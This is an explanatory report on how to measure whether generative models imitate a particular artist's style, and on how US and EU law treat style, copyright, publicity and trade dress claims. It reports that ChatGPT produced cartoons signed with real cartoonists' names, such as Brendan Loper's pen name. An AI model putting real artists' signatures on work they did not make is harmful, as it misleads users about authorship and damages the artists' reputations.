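# Measuring whether a generative model imitates a specific artist's style

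## The question and the terms it needs

Generative models are programs that produce new pictures, music or text after training on large collections of existing works. When a user names an artist, many of them can return something that looks or sounds like that artist's work but matches nothing the artist ever made. Measuring this imitation means determining how strong the likeness is and whether it is specific to that artist or shared by a whole genre. Art historians and scholars of disputed texts worked on parts of this problem long before image generators existed.

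Greg Rutkowski, who paints fantasy landscapes for games such as Magic: The Gathering, is a well-known example. From 2022, users of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, could type a subject followed by his name and receive a scene in his style that he had never painted. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reported 93,000 prompts with his name on that platform alone, about ten times the figure for Picasso or Van Gogh. Rutkowski later gave a figure of more than 400,000, according to PC Gamer. Both figures measure how often people asked for his style, not how closely the images matched it.

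In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version of Stable Diffusion, which no longer produced pictures "in the style of" specific artists on request, as Fortune (2022) reported. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found Rutkowski's style in pictures from version 1.4 but hardly any of it in those from version 2.1. After the second version came out, someone made a generator for Rutkowski's style, as Dupré described in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. People usually build such generators by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of works, such as one artist's.

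### How generators learn and take instructions

To build an image generator, developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures from the web. They train a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, by adding random noise to these pictures and adjusting a neural network until it can remove the noise, using the captions as a guide. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a picture that matches a new caption.

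The network receives the caption as numbers, often produced by CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that CLIP's training pushes a picture and its own caption towards similar encodings, and a picture and another picture's caption towards different ones. CLIP treats an artist's name like any other word. If the name keeps appearing with pictures that share colours and brushwork, CLIP learns to associate it with those features, without a programmer having to describe the style.

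Music generators learn in much the same way, from recordings paired with descriptions or lyrics. Some use diffusion, while others turn sound into a sequence of codes and learn to predict the next one. Many academic models and most industrial ones come without a list of their training material, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

The simplest way to request an artist's style is a short prompt, such as "Artwork from" followed by the artist's name, which Casper and colleagues used. Companies have encouraged users to name artists. The Center for Art Law cites a complaint by artists that quotes Midjourney, another image generator, advising users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style" and suggesting Rutkowski among others.

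The effect of an artist's name in a prompt varies, though. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) compared pictures made from the same prompt and random start, with and without the artist's name. The name changed the picture less in PixArt than in two versions of Stable Diffusion. Longer prompts and additional names also weakened its effect. A finding that a model can or cannot imitate someone therefore holds for the prompts tested and may not hold for others.

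Users can also leave out the artist's name and instead upload a work and ask for a variation, or describe a manner more loosely. In 2026 a fan of the singer Dolly Parton asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and got a new drawing signed BLOPER, the pen name of Brendan Loper, who draws for the magazine but had nothing to do with the picture. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026), drawing on an investigation by Nieman Lab, reported that more than 15 cartoonists were affected.

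### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most software for comparing pictures or recordings first uses a neural network to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. It then compares the embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction when drawn as arrows.

If a network gives an authentic painting the embedding (3, 4) and a generated picture (4, 3), multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Cosine similarity is this sum divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. Each length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A third picture at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the painting, because the sum is 12 − 12 = 0. A fourth at (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1, because doubling both numbers makes the embedding longer without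 changing its direction. Some researchers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 for the first pair.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually none of them corresponds to a single trait such as brushwork. How close two pictures are depends on how the network was trained, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single score. For *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), Dinu, Mihail and colleagues uploaded three works by each of twelve contemporary artists to Google's Gemini and asked for two pastiches of each work. They then measured the distance between originals and pastiches with five networks. For the same pictures, the average distance was 0.064 on a network that captures texture and colour, and 0.699 on VGG19, which they used for perceptual features.

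The choice of network can reverse a comparison. Dinu and colleagues compared Gemini's pastiches with earlier ones by ChatGPT of the same originals. On CLIP, which responds largely to subject matter, Gemini's pastiches were 15.2% closer to the originals than ChatGPT's, but on VGG19 they were 3.7% further away. A similarity of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which network produced it and how unrelated works score on that network.

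### Imitation and replication

In this report, style means the features that recur across an artist's works and by which people recognise them. Choppy brushwork and bright unblended colour are part of Van Gogh's style, while the vase of sunflowers in one of his paintings is content. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, define style in nearly the same way, as a set of elements that often occur together across a body of work. Somepalli and colleagues use a wider definition that includes the look of whole movements. That is reasonable for sorting images but too wide for a dispute about one artist, because a picture can be Impressionist without containing anything peculiar to Monet.

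Style imitation means producing a new work that has an artist's recurring features without reproducing a particular work. Replication means reproducing a particular existing work or a recognisable part of it. Moayeri and colleagues showed that a model can imitate a style while rarely replicating works. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh, each followed by his name, and compared each result with the real painting using embeddings from DINO, a general-purpose image network. The great majority of pairs had a similarity below 0.75, which the researchers regard as far from a duplicate, even though the prompts asked for specific and sometimes very famous paintings. Van Gogh's style still kept appearing in the results. The researchers judged this by eye at this stage of their work, so their evidence that copies are rare is stronger than their evidence that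 the style persists.

Software that searches for replicas will miss this kind of output because it needs an original to match. A typical tool is SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a study of images that generators have memorised, counts a training image as replicated if at least one of ten generated pictures has an SSCD similarity above 0.7 with it. A new dragon in Rutkowski's style has no original, so a search through all his paintings would correctly find no match.

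The way such networks are trained adds to the problem. Developers typically blur an image or shift its colours, then teach the network to treat the altered versions as the same. This suits copy detection, since a recoloured copy is still a copy. But colour and texture are a large part of style, and Somepalli and colleagues point out that this training pushes the network to ignore style. They tested the effect on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt, finding the nearest match for each query picture in the rest of the collection. With SSCD, the match was by the same artist in 36.0% of cases, against 64.6% with their own network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which they trained to give images of similar style similar embeddings. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.09% of cases, so SSCD does retain some information about authorship. Part of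 that may be subject matter, because painters return to their subjects.

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) uses "style copy" in a narrower sense, for an image that keeps the overall look of one training image while the objects or their geometry differ. It sorts 1,200 pairs of images into some 25 exact or near-exact copies, 200 style copies and 1,000 unrelated pairs. Because the label depends on only two images, it does not show whether the look recurs in anyone's work, and so whether it is an artist's style. In music, understanding of how to evaluate even replication objectively is still limited, according to *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026).

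One output can both imitate a style and copy specific content. The Parton cartoon was a new drawing in a familiar style, but its signature was copied from Loper's cartoons. A full replica also carries the artist's style and will score high on any good style measure, so it makes sense to search for near-copies first and then score the style of the remaining outputs.

### Four questions

Someone who complains that a model has taken an artist's style may be making any of several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

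- Does the artist have a recognisable style, one that sets the works apart from those of similar artists?
- Does the model's output carry that style?
- Does the likeness come from the artist's own works, through training or in some other way?
- Does the law attach consequences to it?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. If nobody can tell an illustrator's pictures from those of a dozen colleagues in the same genre, a generated picture that resembles the illustrator's work also resembles the colleagues' work, so a high similarity score does not show that the model imitates that illustrator in particular.

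Establishing where a likeness came from is harder than establishing that it exists. In the pastiche experiment the originals were part of the request, so the likeness could come straight from the upload, whatever Google had used for training. In Rutkowski's case, it is unclear why the likeness disappeared. Somepalli and colleagues refer to a report that his work was missing from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which would explain the change. But Fortune also noted that the second version had a new text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, and a new encoder might have lost the link between his name and his pictures. The output would look the same either way. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) add in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that developers train some models on the output of earlier models, and the people whose works lay behind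 that output can then no longer be traced.

Casper and colleagues argue that decisions about copyright liability should take into account what a model is able to imitate, because systems often go through several rounds of training that obscure the connection between data and output. Ability is easier to test from outside. However, a court can't learn from such a test how the model acquired the ability, and a model that learned a style from an artist's followers might also pass.

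Hutiri and colleagues note that imitating a style is typically not copyright infringement. Copyright protects expression, the concrete form an author gives to an idea. Other rights may cover a person's name or voice.

### Who asks, and what they would do with the answer

Artists are usually the first to ask whether a model imitates their style. Fortune (2023) reported that Kelly McKernan, a painter and illustrator in Nashville, noticed pictures online that were eerily close to their own work and that users had apparently made by entering McKernan's name. Strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether the Parton cartoon was his. A measurement could help these artists support a complaint or show that a picture is not theirs.

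*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 99% disliked generative AI and 80% believed they were competing with it. The researchers recruited largely through social media and presented the survey as a study of workplace effects, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with strong negative views. They did not measure imitation. Musicians have similar complaints. AI music that imitates living artists has appeared on streaming platforms without their consent, according to the ethics statement in *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning* (2026).

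Artists are less certain that the models have reproduced their style. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), an earlier study by largely the same group as the Gemini experiment, the twelve artists rated how far they recognised their own artistic language in ChatGPT's pastiches, and the mean was 3.58 out of 10. Gemini's pastiches later averaged 4.99. One artist, Philip Patkowitsch, thought Gemini presented his works better, but only because it had used parts of the original image, and he raised the issue of copyright infringement. The group was small, most of the artists came from one gallery, and they knew from the questionnaire that Gemini had made the pictures.

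The artists' grades can also be used to check whether VGG19 measures style much as artists judge it. The earlier study converted the mean grade of 3.58 into a distance of 0.642, close to the VGG19 average of 0.648. The same conversion turns the 4.99 for Gemini's pastiches into a distance of about 0.50, but their VGG19 distance was higher than before, at 0.699. The earlier agreement was probably a coincidence, since the VGG19 distance rose even though the artists found the new pastiches closer to their own work.

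Courts would use measurements as evidence, so they would need to know how often the method is wrong. Developers can use them to test a model before release and to check whether a safeguard works, and for these purposes a few false alarms do little harm. After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons, but it still put real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons, which testing the output would have caught.

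Licensing bodies and rights holders want to know when permission or payment is due. In June 2026, organisations of artists, songwriters and managers wrote a joint letter calling for meaningful consent, payment and transparency. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose extending consent beyond training, so that artists could also set conditions on what users generate and where the results may circulate. Their system would check each request against the rights holders' conditions. This is easy when a request names an artist, but the fan who wanted a cartoon of Dolly Parton named only a magazine, and someone would have had to examine the drawing to connect it with Loper.

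## Where the law places the line between style and protected expression

Copyright protects the particular form of a work but leaves everyone free to use the ideas and techniques behind it. Style is hard to classify because it concerns both how an artist works and what the finished picture looks like. In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco found US court opinions about evenly split between treating style as protected expression and treating it as an idea or technique that anyone may use.

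The line is hard to draw partly because "style" has several meanings. Sobel (2024) points out in *Elements of Style* that it can refer to a genre such as pointillism, one artist's manner, or the look of a single work. Judges often use it in the last sense, so a ruling that protects the "style" of a poster may give its artist no control over new pictures in the same manner.

### Ideas and expression

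The US Supreme Court drew the basic distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), where it held that copyright covered a book describing a method of bookkeeping but not the method itself, which only a patent could have protected. As a comparison, the Court said that writing a treatise on perspective gives no exclusive right to draw in perspective, even if nobody knew the method before. The Court treated pictures differently if they were made for the pleasure of looking at them, and Buccafusco reads the opinion as accepting copyright in those. An artist who invents a way of drawing can therefore own the copyright in every picture they make with it but has no right to the way of drawing.

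Congress put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976, which denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form a work presents it. This keeps copyright from serving as a substitute for a patent, which requires an official examination and expires much sooner. It also leaves later authors free to use the basic materials of culture.

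Finding the line within a particular work is harder. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand imagined removing more and more detail from a play, so that the full text becomes a detailed plot, then an outline, and finally a bare theme such as lovers from hostile families. Protection stops somewhere in this series, but Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

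A painting can be described at the same series of levels, from the exact arrangement of brushstrokes to a general label such as "Impressionist". Buccafusco uses Impressionism to show why the distinction between idea and expression gives no clear answer for style. The Impressionists painted in short, visible dabs, paired complementary colours to make shadows, and laid fresh paint over wet paint. These methods concern how they painted rather than what they painted, so on the usual account they are expression. Yet if the first Impressionist had owned them, nobody else would have been free to paint that way.

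Judge Lewis Kaplan went further in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005) and doubted that the distinction between idea and expression works for pictures. A photographer had photographed a young man in a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery, and the brewer had someone else reshoot the picture with changes. Kaplan reasoned that two writers can explain relativity in different words, but that a visual artist's idea is partly to show a subject in a particular way. He preferred to ask directly whether the protected elements of the two photographs were similar. Buccafusco objects that this moves the problem without solving it. Kaplan also held that copyright in a photograph largely protects how it shows its subject, and a famous photographer's style is part of that.

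### How courts compare two works

A copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copying took too much protected expression. Courts look at similarity for both purposes and often confuse the two. Similarity in unprotected elements can help prove copying, but copying is unlawful only if the works are substantially similar in their protected expression. So even if a measurement showed beyond doubt that a generated picture derived from an artist's works, the artist could still lose.

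Sobel describes the two most influential tests, each of which has an analytic half and a holistic half. Under *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), from the federal appeals court for New York, experts may take the works apart to help decide whether the defendant copied. Ordinary members of the audience then decide whether the defendant took too much of what pleases them. Under *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), from the appeals court for California and other western states, an "extrinsic" test first applies criteria that an expert can list and analyse. An "intrinsic" test then relies on the response of an ordinary reasonable person, without experts.

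In the western courts, a judge can end a case for lack of extrinsic similarity, the analytic half of the test, before a jury gives its overall impression. A program that scores pictures feature by feature resembles the extrinsic test, but that doesn't settle whether a court would admit its results. Neither test allows a score to replace the ordinary viewer's response.

Before comparing two works, courts set aside whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas and the stock elements of a genre. When the similarity is one of style, removing unprotected elements one by one can leave nothing to compare, because anyone may use sketchy lines, bright colours or block lettering. However, copyright can protect an original combination of unprotected elements.

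In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer who had pictured Michael Jordan leaping with a basketball sued Nike for making its own photograph based on the same idea. Nobody can own a pose, a camera angle or a kind of lighting, but the first photographer's combination of them was protected. The court found no infringement because Nike's photographer had combined his own choices of angle, lighting and framing.

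Sobel thinks that style is harder for these tests to handle than anything else in a picture. A judge can list a novel's plot, characters and setting, but a painting has far more elements, and its style is their combined effect, which is lost when they are examined separately. Most people can see that the *Mona Lisa* and Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* differ in style without knowing the word "pointillism", but a court has to give reasons for its conclusion.

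### Two picture cases

Saul Steinberg drew a cover for *The New Yorker* that showed the world as a self-centred Manhattan resident might see it. City blocks fill the foreground, with the Hudson River behind them. Beyond the river, the rest of the United States is a dull rectangle, and Japan, Russia and China are specks on the horizon. Columbia Pictures used the same device in a poster for its film *Moscow on the Hudson*, but the poster looked in the opposite direction and showed the film's characters in front of different landmarks.

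In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal court in New York ruled for Steinberg without a trial. Judge Stanton wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'" and described what Steinberg's picture and Columbia's had in common. Both showed less detail in the distance, used the same childlike, spiky lettering, and had a narrow blue wash for the sky and a red band for the horizon. Some of the windows, cars and signs were so alike that a viewer could mistake one picture's for the other's.

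Sobel treats the decision as a leading example of infringement by style, but it is weaker support for protecting an artist's style as a whole. Stanton compared the poster with one particular cover, and the similarities he listed included subject matter as well as style, since both pictures looked down over about four city blocks and across a river to the world beyond. In this report's terms, the poster both replicated recognisable parts of a work and imitated a style. The ruling leaves open whether a Steinberg-like drawing of some other scene would infringe.

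Buccafusco criticises how Stanton reached the result. Stanton called the sketchy, whimsical manner one of Steinberg's "hallmarks", which a judge could know only from Steinberg's other work or his reputation. Stanton also asked whether an ordinary observer would recognise the poster as taken from Steinberg. Such recognition is good evidence of copying, but it does not show that the poster took too much.

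In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), by contrast, the appeals court found no infringement. A wildlife painter had sold the copyright in a painting of cardinals and later painted a similar picture of the birds. The court considered the copyright in a painting of almost photographic accuracy "weak", because the bird's anatomy, plumage and posture leave the artist little freedom. It contrasted this with Monet's paintings of the light on Rouen Cathedral, in which ordinary viewers could more easily tell the building from the artist's effect.

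Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor whom both Sobel and Buccafusco cite, replies that realism is also a style. A live cardinal does not look flat, motionless and shadowless against a pure white background, but viewers have learned to ignore these conventions. Sobel takes a narrower lesson from the case, that courts discount the features viewers ignore and give weight to those they notice.

The two decisions also show why a raw similarity score would mislead a court. Most networks will score two careful paintings of a cardinal as similar because they show the same bird. To find out what the painter contributed, a researcher would also have to score cardinals by other painters in the same tradition and see how much more alike the disputed pair is.

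### One work or a whole body of work

An artist whose complaint is about style usually cannot point to a single copied picture. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), a painter of abstract works with overlapping rays of bright colour alleged that a Starbucks campaign used similar patterns after she declined an agency's approach about it. She argued that the advertisements took the "core" of several of her works. The New York court dismissed the case because she had to show substantial similarity to a particular work, and rays, colours and shapes in general were concepts that nobody could own.

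Other trial courts have reasoned similarly. In *Todd v. Montana Silversmiths* (2005), a jewellery designer asked a Colorado court to consider the "creative gestalt", or overall effect, of her work. The court found the notion too imprecise for predictable law. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors who sued over the training of Meta's Llama language models argued that Llama could mimic their writing. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is."

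Courts have been more willing to protect fictional characters than style. In *MGM v. Honda* (1995), a California court blocked a car commercial whose hero resembled James Bond, relying on traits Bond had developed over sixteen films. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit appeals court protected Batman's car, the Batmobile, although its appearance had changed between comics, television and film. Under that court's test, a character is protected if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive.

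Sobel infers from these character cases that no absolute rule stops a court from finding protected expression across several works. He adds that no federal appeals court has confirmed, in a binding opinion, the rule against combining an artist's works. This fairly describes how unsettled the law is. But a character is much more definite than a manner of painting, so an artist who relied on these cases would be asking a court to extend them.

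### Three views of what the law should protect

Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, argues that style in this report's sense, a likeness to an artist's whole body of work, lies outside copyright. He reasons that copyright applies to individual works, and that an artist's general style is too abstract to count as expression and must remain free for everyone to learn from. He considers a loose resemblance to one earlier picture ordinary copying, to which courts should apply the usual test.

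Bracha also denies that generative AI gives lawmakers a reason to change this. Copyright exists because copying a finished work costs much less than creating it, so without protection authors might not recover what they spent. He argues that even if we ignore everything an artist has spent on developing a style, a generator still makes the next picture far more cheaply than the artist does. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from cheap production, which he thinks may be a serious problem for artists but not one that copyright can solve.

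That argument fits commercial illustration in a common style better than it fits Greg Rutkowski's case. People who typed his name wanted his look specifically, and even a very cheap generator could not have met that demand without learning it. The cost of developing his style therefore matters more in his case than Bracha allows. Bracha's point about individual works does not depend on the cost argument, but it has its own difficulty, because he has to regard the character cases as too lax.

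Sobel defines style as the combined effect of many expressive choices, and since copyright can protect original combinations, it can sometimes protect style. His opening example is Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in the animation industry. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and published the resulting model. Sobel finds that its output shares meaningful aesthetic similarities with her work, even though the compositions differ. Mengert thought the model had picked up brush textures and some colours and shapes, but she did not see her own decisions in the characters and said it was not really mimicking her style. The holistic test relies on the response of an ordinary observer, who may therefore report an imitation that the artist does not recognise.

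Sobel uses a hypothetical to show that the single-work rule cannot settle the matter. A painter has made 500 portraits, and a user asks an image generator for a portrait in her style. No jury could find the resulting picture substantially similar to any one of the 500, and Sobel accepts that it does not infringe. He then supposes that the painter has also published all 500 in one book and that the user asks for page 501. The generator returns the same picture, but a jury could now find it substantially similar to the book, and Sobel concludes that it infringes. Under the single-work rule, artists could therefore gain broader rights just by repackaging their works.

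Opponents dispute the example's assumption that a jury could find the new picture similar to the book in its protected expression when it is not similar to any page. Sobel answers that a whole can be original when none of its parts is, just as a phrase can be original although each shorter piece of it is too slight to protect. This makes such a case possible, but it does not show that the recurring features of any real painter's work amount to protected expression. The picture cases he cites offer little help. In the closest one, a trial court, at an early stage of the case, considered several works by one photographer together when comparing them with a music video.

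Buccafusco would find infringement only if the defendant had taken both the formal features of a work and the content to which the artist applied them, because he sees a copyrighted work as a union of form and content. He relies on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that style includes what an artist chooses to show as well as how the artist shows it.

His examples make the proposal easy to apply at first. Jean-Michel Basquiat is not known to have painted Snoop Dogg, so a generated portrait of the rapper in Basquiat's style would not infringe. Basquiat did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would compare the visual form of a generated portrait of Freddy with that of Basquiat's. Steinberg would still win, because the poster applied similar forms to much the same view of New York, but he could not stop a poster that showed Washington or Beijing in a similar way.

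The proposal still requires someone to decide how alike two subjects must be. Buccafusco says that the copyright owner of Monet's first Impressionist water lilies could not object to Impressionist roses or orchids, but a court could also describe all of these as flowers. Abstract art has no subject to compare, so a judge can consider only its formal features. One clear practical merit of the proposal, however, is that it makes style and subject separate findings that need separate evidence.

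He also warns against letting protection grow with an artist's output or fame. If six painters each made one of six similar pictures, each would hold rights to one picture. He sees no reason why one painter who made all six should also hold rights to the possible pictures that fall between them.

All three writers agree that a new picture in an artist's style does not infringe if it is not substantially similar to any of the artist's works, at least if the artist has published them separately. This is the most common kind of case, and a new dragon in Rutkowski's style would normally be an example. Nielsen (2025), in *The Protection of "Style" Under Copyright*, accepts that copyright now places almost no limit on such imitation and proposes to change that with a test derived from the character cases. The test first requires proof of copying, then excludes works that do not specifically attempt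 to replicate an artist's style, and finally requires substantial similarity. A prompt containing the artist's name would be obvious evidence of such an attempt.

### Style and the market

Style can matter in a copyright case even if copyright does not protect it. Developers copy works to train their models, and in US courts they usually defend this copying as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh several factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the copied work.

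The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) discusses both. The Office regards training as least defensible when a model produces output substantially similar to the works in its training data. It places many uses in between, such as training a music model on recordings to make new recordings for the same listeners. It also rejects the argument that training does not use a work's expression, pointing out that developers choose attractive images because they want attractive output. Bracha takes the opposite view, that a copy used strictly for training does not infringe because nobody looks at it for its expression.

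The Copyright Office's view is that any effect on the market can count, including the effect of works that copy nothing. It says AI systems work at such speed and scale that they could dilute the market for works of the same kind as their training data. The Office includes stylistic imitation in this, even where the output is not substantially similar to any particular work. The National Law Review reports that the Office also notes that copyright does not protect style. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* that these statements appear neither in controlling case law nor in the Copyright Act. The firm expects that they would weaken the fair use defence if courts adopted them.

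Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* rejects the theory outright. The advocacy group argues that the theory would turn copyright from a law about copying into a law about competition. Writing students read novels and may later publish competing ones, and music software lets amateurs release songs that compete with professional recordings. The group quotes law professor Edward Lee, who objects that copyright would become a "general monopoly against competition posed by noninfringing works".

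The comparison with students does not fully answer the Office's argument, which depends on speed and scale. But the critics are right that nobody has said how much competition would be too much, and the Office called the question uncharted territory. Its report does not bind judges, and Public Knowledge observed that courts deciding AI cases since then had ignored it. In *Kadrey*, however, Chhabria accepted that dilution could weigh heavily against a developer, though he ruled for Meta, partly because the plaintiffs had brought no meaningful evidence of it.

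An artist making this argument would need evidence about commissions, prices and sales. A similarity score could show that buyers had a close substitute, but not that they used it.

### Identity and origin

Other laws protect the link between a person and what the public associates with them. In many US states, a right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. *Isbell v. Suno*, a case against the maker of the Suno song generator, relies on this kind of protection.

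Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, argues that the right of publicity could extend to artistic style. California's statute lists name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, but courts applying California law have protected more than these. In *Midler v. Ford*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an advertisement had misappropriated Bette Midler's identity by imitating her voice, although it used neither her name nor her picture. In *White v. Samsung*, the same court let the television presenter Vanna White sue over a robot dressed like her and posed at a game board like the one on her show. Yi reasons that a style the public connects with one artist is also part of that artist's identity.

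Both cases concerned the person, though. A voice comes from the singer's body, and the robot represented a particular woman at her workplace. A picture of a dragon shows nothing of the painter, even if admirers can guess whose style it follows. Yi offers the argument as a starting point for lawmakers and cites no decision that protects a visual style this way. For now, singers whose voices a model imitates can get more help from the cases than painters can.

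Yi also compares style with architecture. US copyright covers a building's overall form and the arrangement of its elements, but not standard features such as arches and columns. The comparison supports protecting original combinations, which Sobel also supports. It is less useful for an artist's recurring style, because the statute protects a particular design and not everything an architect might build in the same manner.

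An artist can also bring a trademark claim against an imitator, but the claim depends on confusion. It can concern trade dress, which is a product's overall look when buyers take it as a sign of who made it. It can also concern false endorsement, which means misleading people about whether someone approved or was involved in a product. In *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha* (1992), a New York court temporarily stopped the sale of artworks in the distinctive style of a series called *Women in Cafés*. A Georgia court reached the opposite conclusion in *Leigh v. Warner Bros.* (1998), so artists cannot rely on this argument.

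Bracha would keep style out of copyright, but he thinks false attribution is a distinct harm that deserves its own remedy. He has in mind a right to accurate information about who made a work, which would not stop anyone from using a style. The cartoons that ChatGPT signed with Brendan Loper's pen name are a clear example of this harm, and the signature would be easier to prove than the imitation of his style.

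### Andersen v. Stability AI

*Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closest to testing these theories on image generators. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists, including Kelly McKernan, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in January 2023. They later added Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. The original complaint alleged copyright infringement and violation of California's right of publicity.

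The artists' complaint describes a work "in the style of" an artist as one that others would accept as that artist's own. A researcher could test this demanding standard by asking people who know the artist's work to tell real pictures from generated ones. Bracha thinks the theory fails in copyright because the standard concerns a whole body of work.

The copyright claims that survived do not depend on style imitation. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the artists to pursue the argument that the models contain their works, so that distributing a model amounts to distributing the works. He noted that this depends on whether the systems contain protected works in some form, a question he left for a later stage. Evidence of style imitation would not answer that question, because a model can learn a style without storing any recoverable picture.

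The artists also claim trade dress infringement and false endorsement. According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a summary of a June 2025 order, the artists argued that their trade dress claim required them to compare their works with all the training data. The court disagreed, because that claim requires only a comparison with the output. It also found the training data irrelevant to false endorsement. Unlike the copyright claims, these two therefore don't require proof of where a likeness came from.

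The artists who brought the first copyright suit against generative AI companies are unlikely to get a ruling on fair use before 2027. In February, the court was reported to have postponed the hearing on summary judgment, at which a judge can decide issues without a trial, from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*, 2026). The trial was originally due to begin in September 2026.

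### Pastiche in the European Union

A 2001 European Union directive allows member states to permit the use of protected works for caricature, parody or pastiche, and a 2019 directive requires them to let users rely on this exception when they upload material to large sharing platforms. Someone who took only an artist's general style would not need the exception, because it is a defence for using protected material. The first step in a European dispute is therefore also to find out whether the output contains anything recognisable from a particular work.

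### What each legal route would require

The same generated picture could succeed on one of these routes and fail on another, since each calls for a different comparison.

| Legal route | What the claimant or defendant has to show | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: proof of copying | The output derives from the artist's work | Whether the likeness is closer than independent creation or a shared genre would explain, and whether the developer or user had access to the work |
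| Copyright: substantial similarity | The output takes too much protected expression from a particular work | Likeness to that work after removing ideas and stock elements, and the response of ordinary viewers |
| Copyright: style as a combination of choices (Sobel) | The artist's choices form a protected combination, and the output takes it | Which choices recur together in the artist's works, how rare the combination is among similar artists, and whether the output contains it |
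| Copyright: form and content together (Buccafusco's proposal) | The output takes both from the same work | Likeness of subject and likeness of form, scored separately against one work |
| Fair use: market dilution | Output from the trained model harms the market for the artist's works | Changes in sales, prices and commissions compared with similar artists whom the model does not imitate |
| Copyright: works stored in a model | The model contains protected works in some form | Whether particular training images can be recovered from the model |
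| Trade dress and false endorsement | People are likely to be misled about who made or approved the output | How many relevant buyers name the artist as its maker or sponsor, compared with a control picture |
| Right of publicity | A commercial use takes the person's identity | How many members of the public identify that person from the output without seeing a name |
| EU pastiche exception | The use of a protected work counts as pastiche | Which recognisable elements come from a particular work, and how far the output departs from it |

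## How paintings are attributed to an artist

Art historians attribute a painting, or decide who made it, partly by working out which features are unique to one painter. A court would face much the same question if an artist complained about a generative model. Art historians' methods, and several attempts to automate part of this work, show which similarities are good evidence and which are misleading.

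### Provenance, technical examination and connoisseurship

Provenance is the history of a painting's ownership, which researchers reconstruct from letters and other documents. A complete record is strong evidence, but some genuine works lack one. Smith, Holt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings* that Pollock bartered some of his pictures, so there may be authentic Pollocks whose history nobody can trace.

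In a technical examination, conservators identify a painting's pigments and use X-rays and infrared light to see the layers under the surface. In *A digital technique for art authentication*, Lyu, Rockmore and Farid (2004) cite the best-known success, the exposure of Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers. Scientists measured a lead isotope in the paint and compared it with the amount a picture from Vermeer's time should contain. Materials can rule a painter out more easily than they can identify one. For example, after a film showed Pollock at work at the height of his career, many people began pouring paint, and their pictures are the same age as his and use similar materials.

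Connoisseurship is the judgement of specialists who know an artist's work closely. They compare a disputed painting with those in the catalogue raisonné, the accepted list of the artist's works, and decide whether the same artist painted it.

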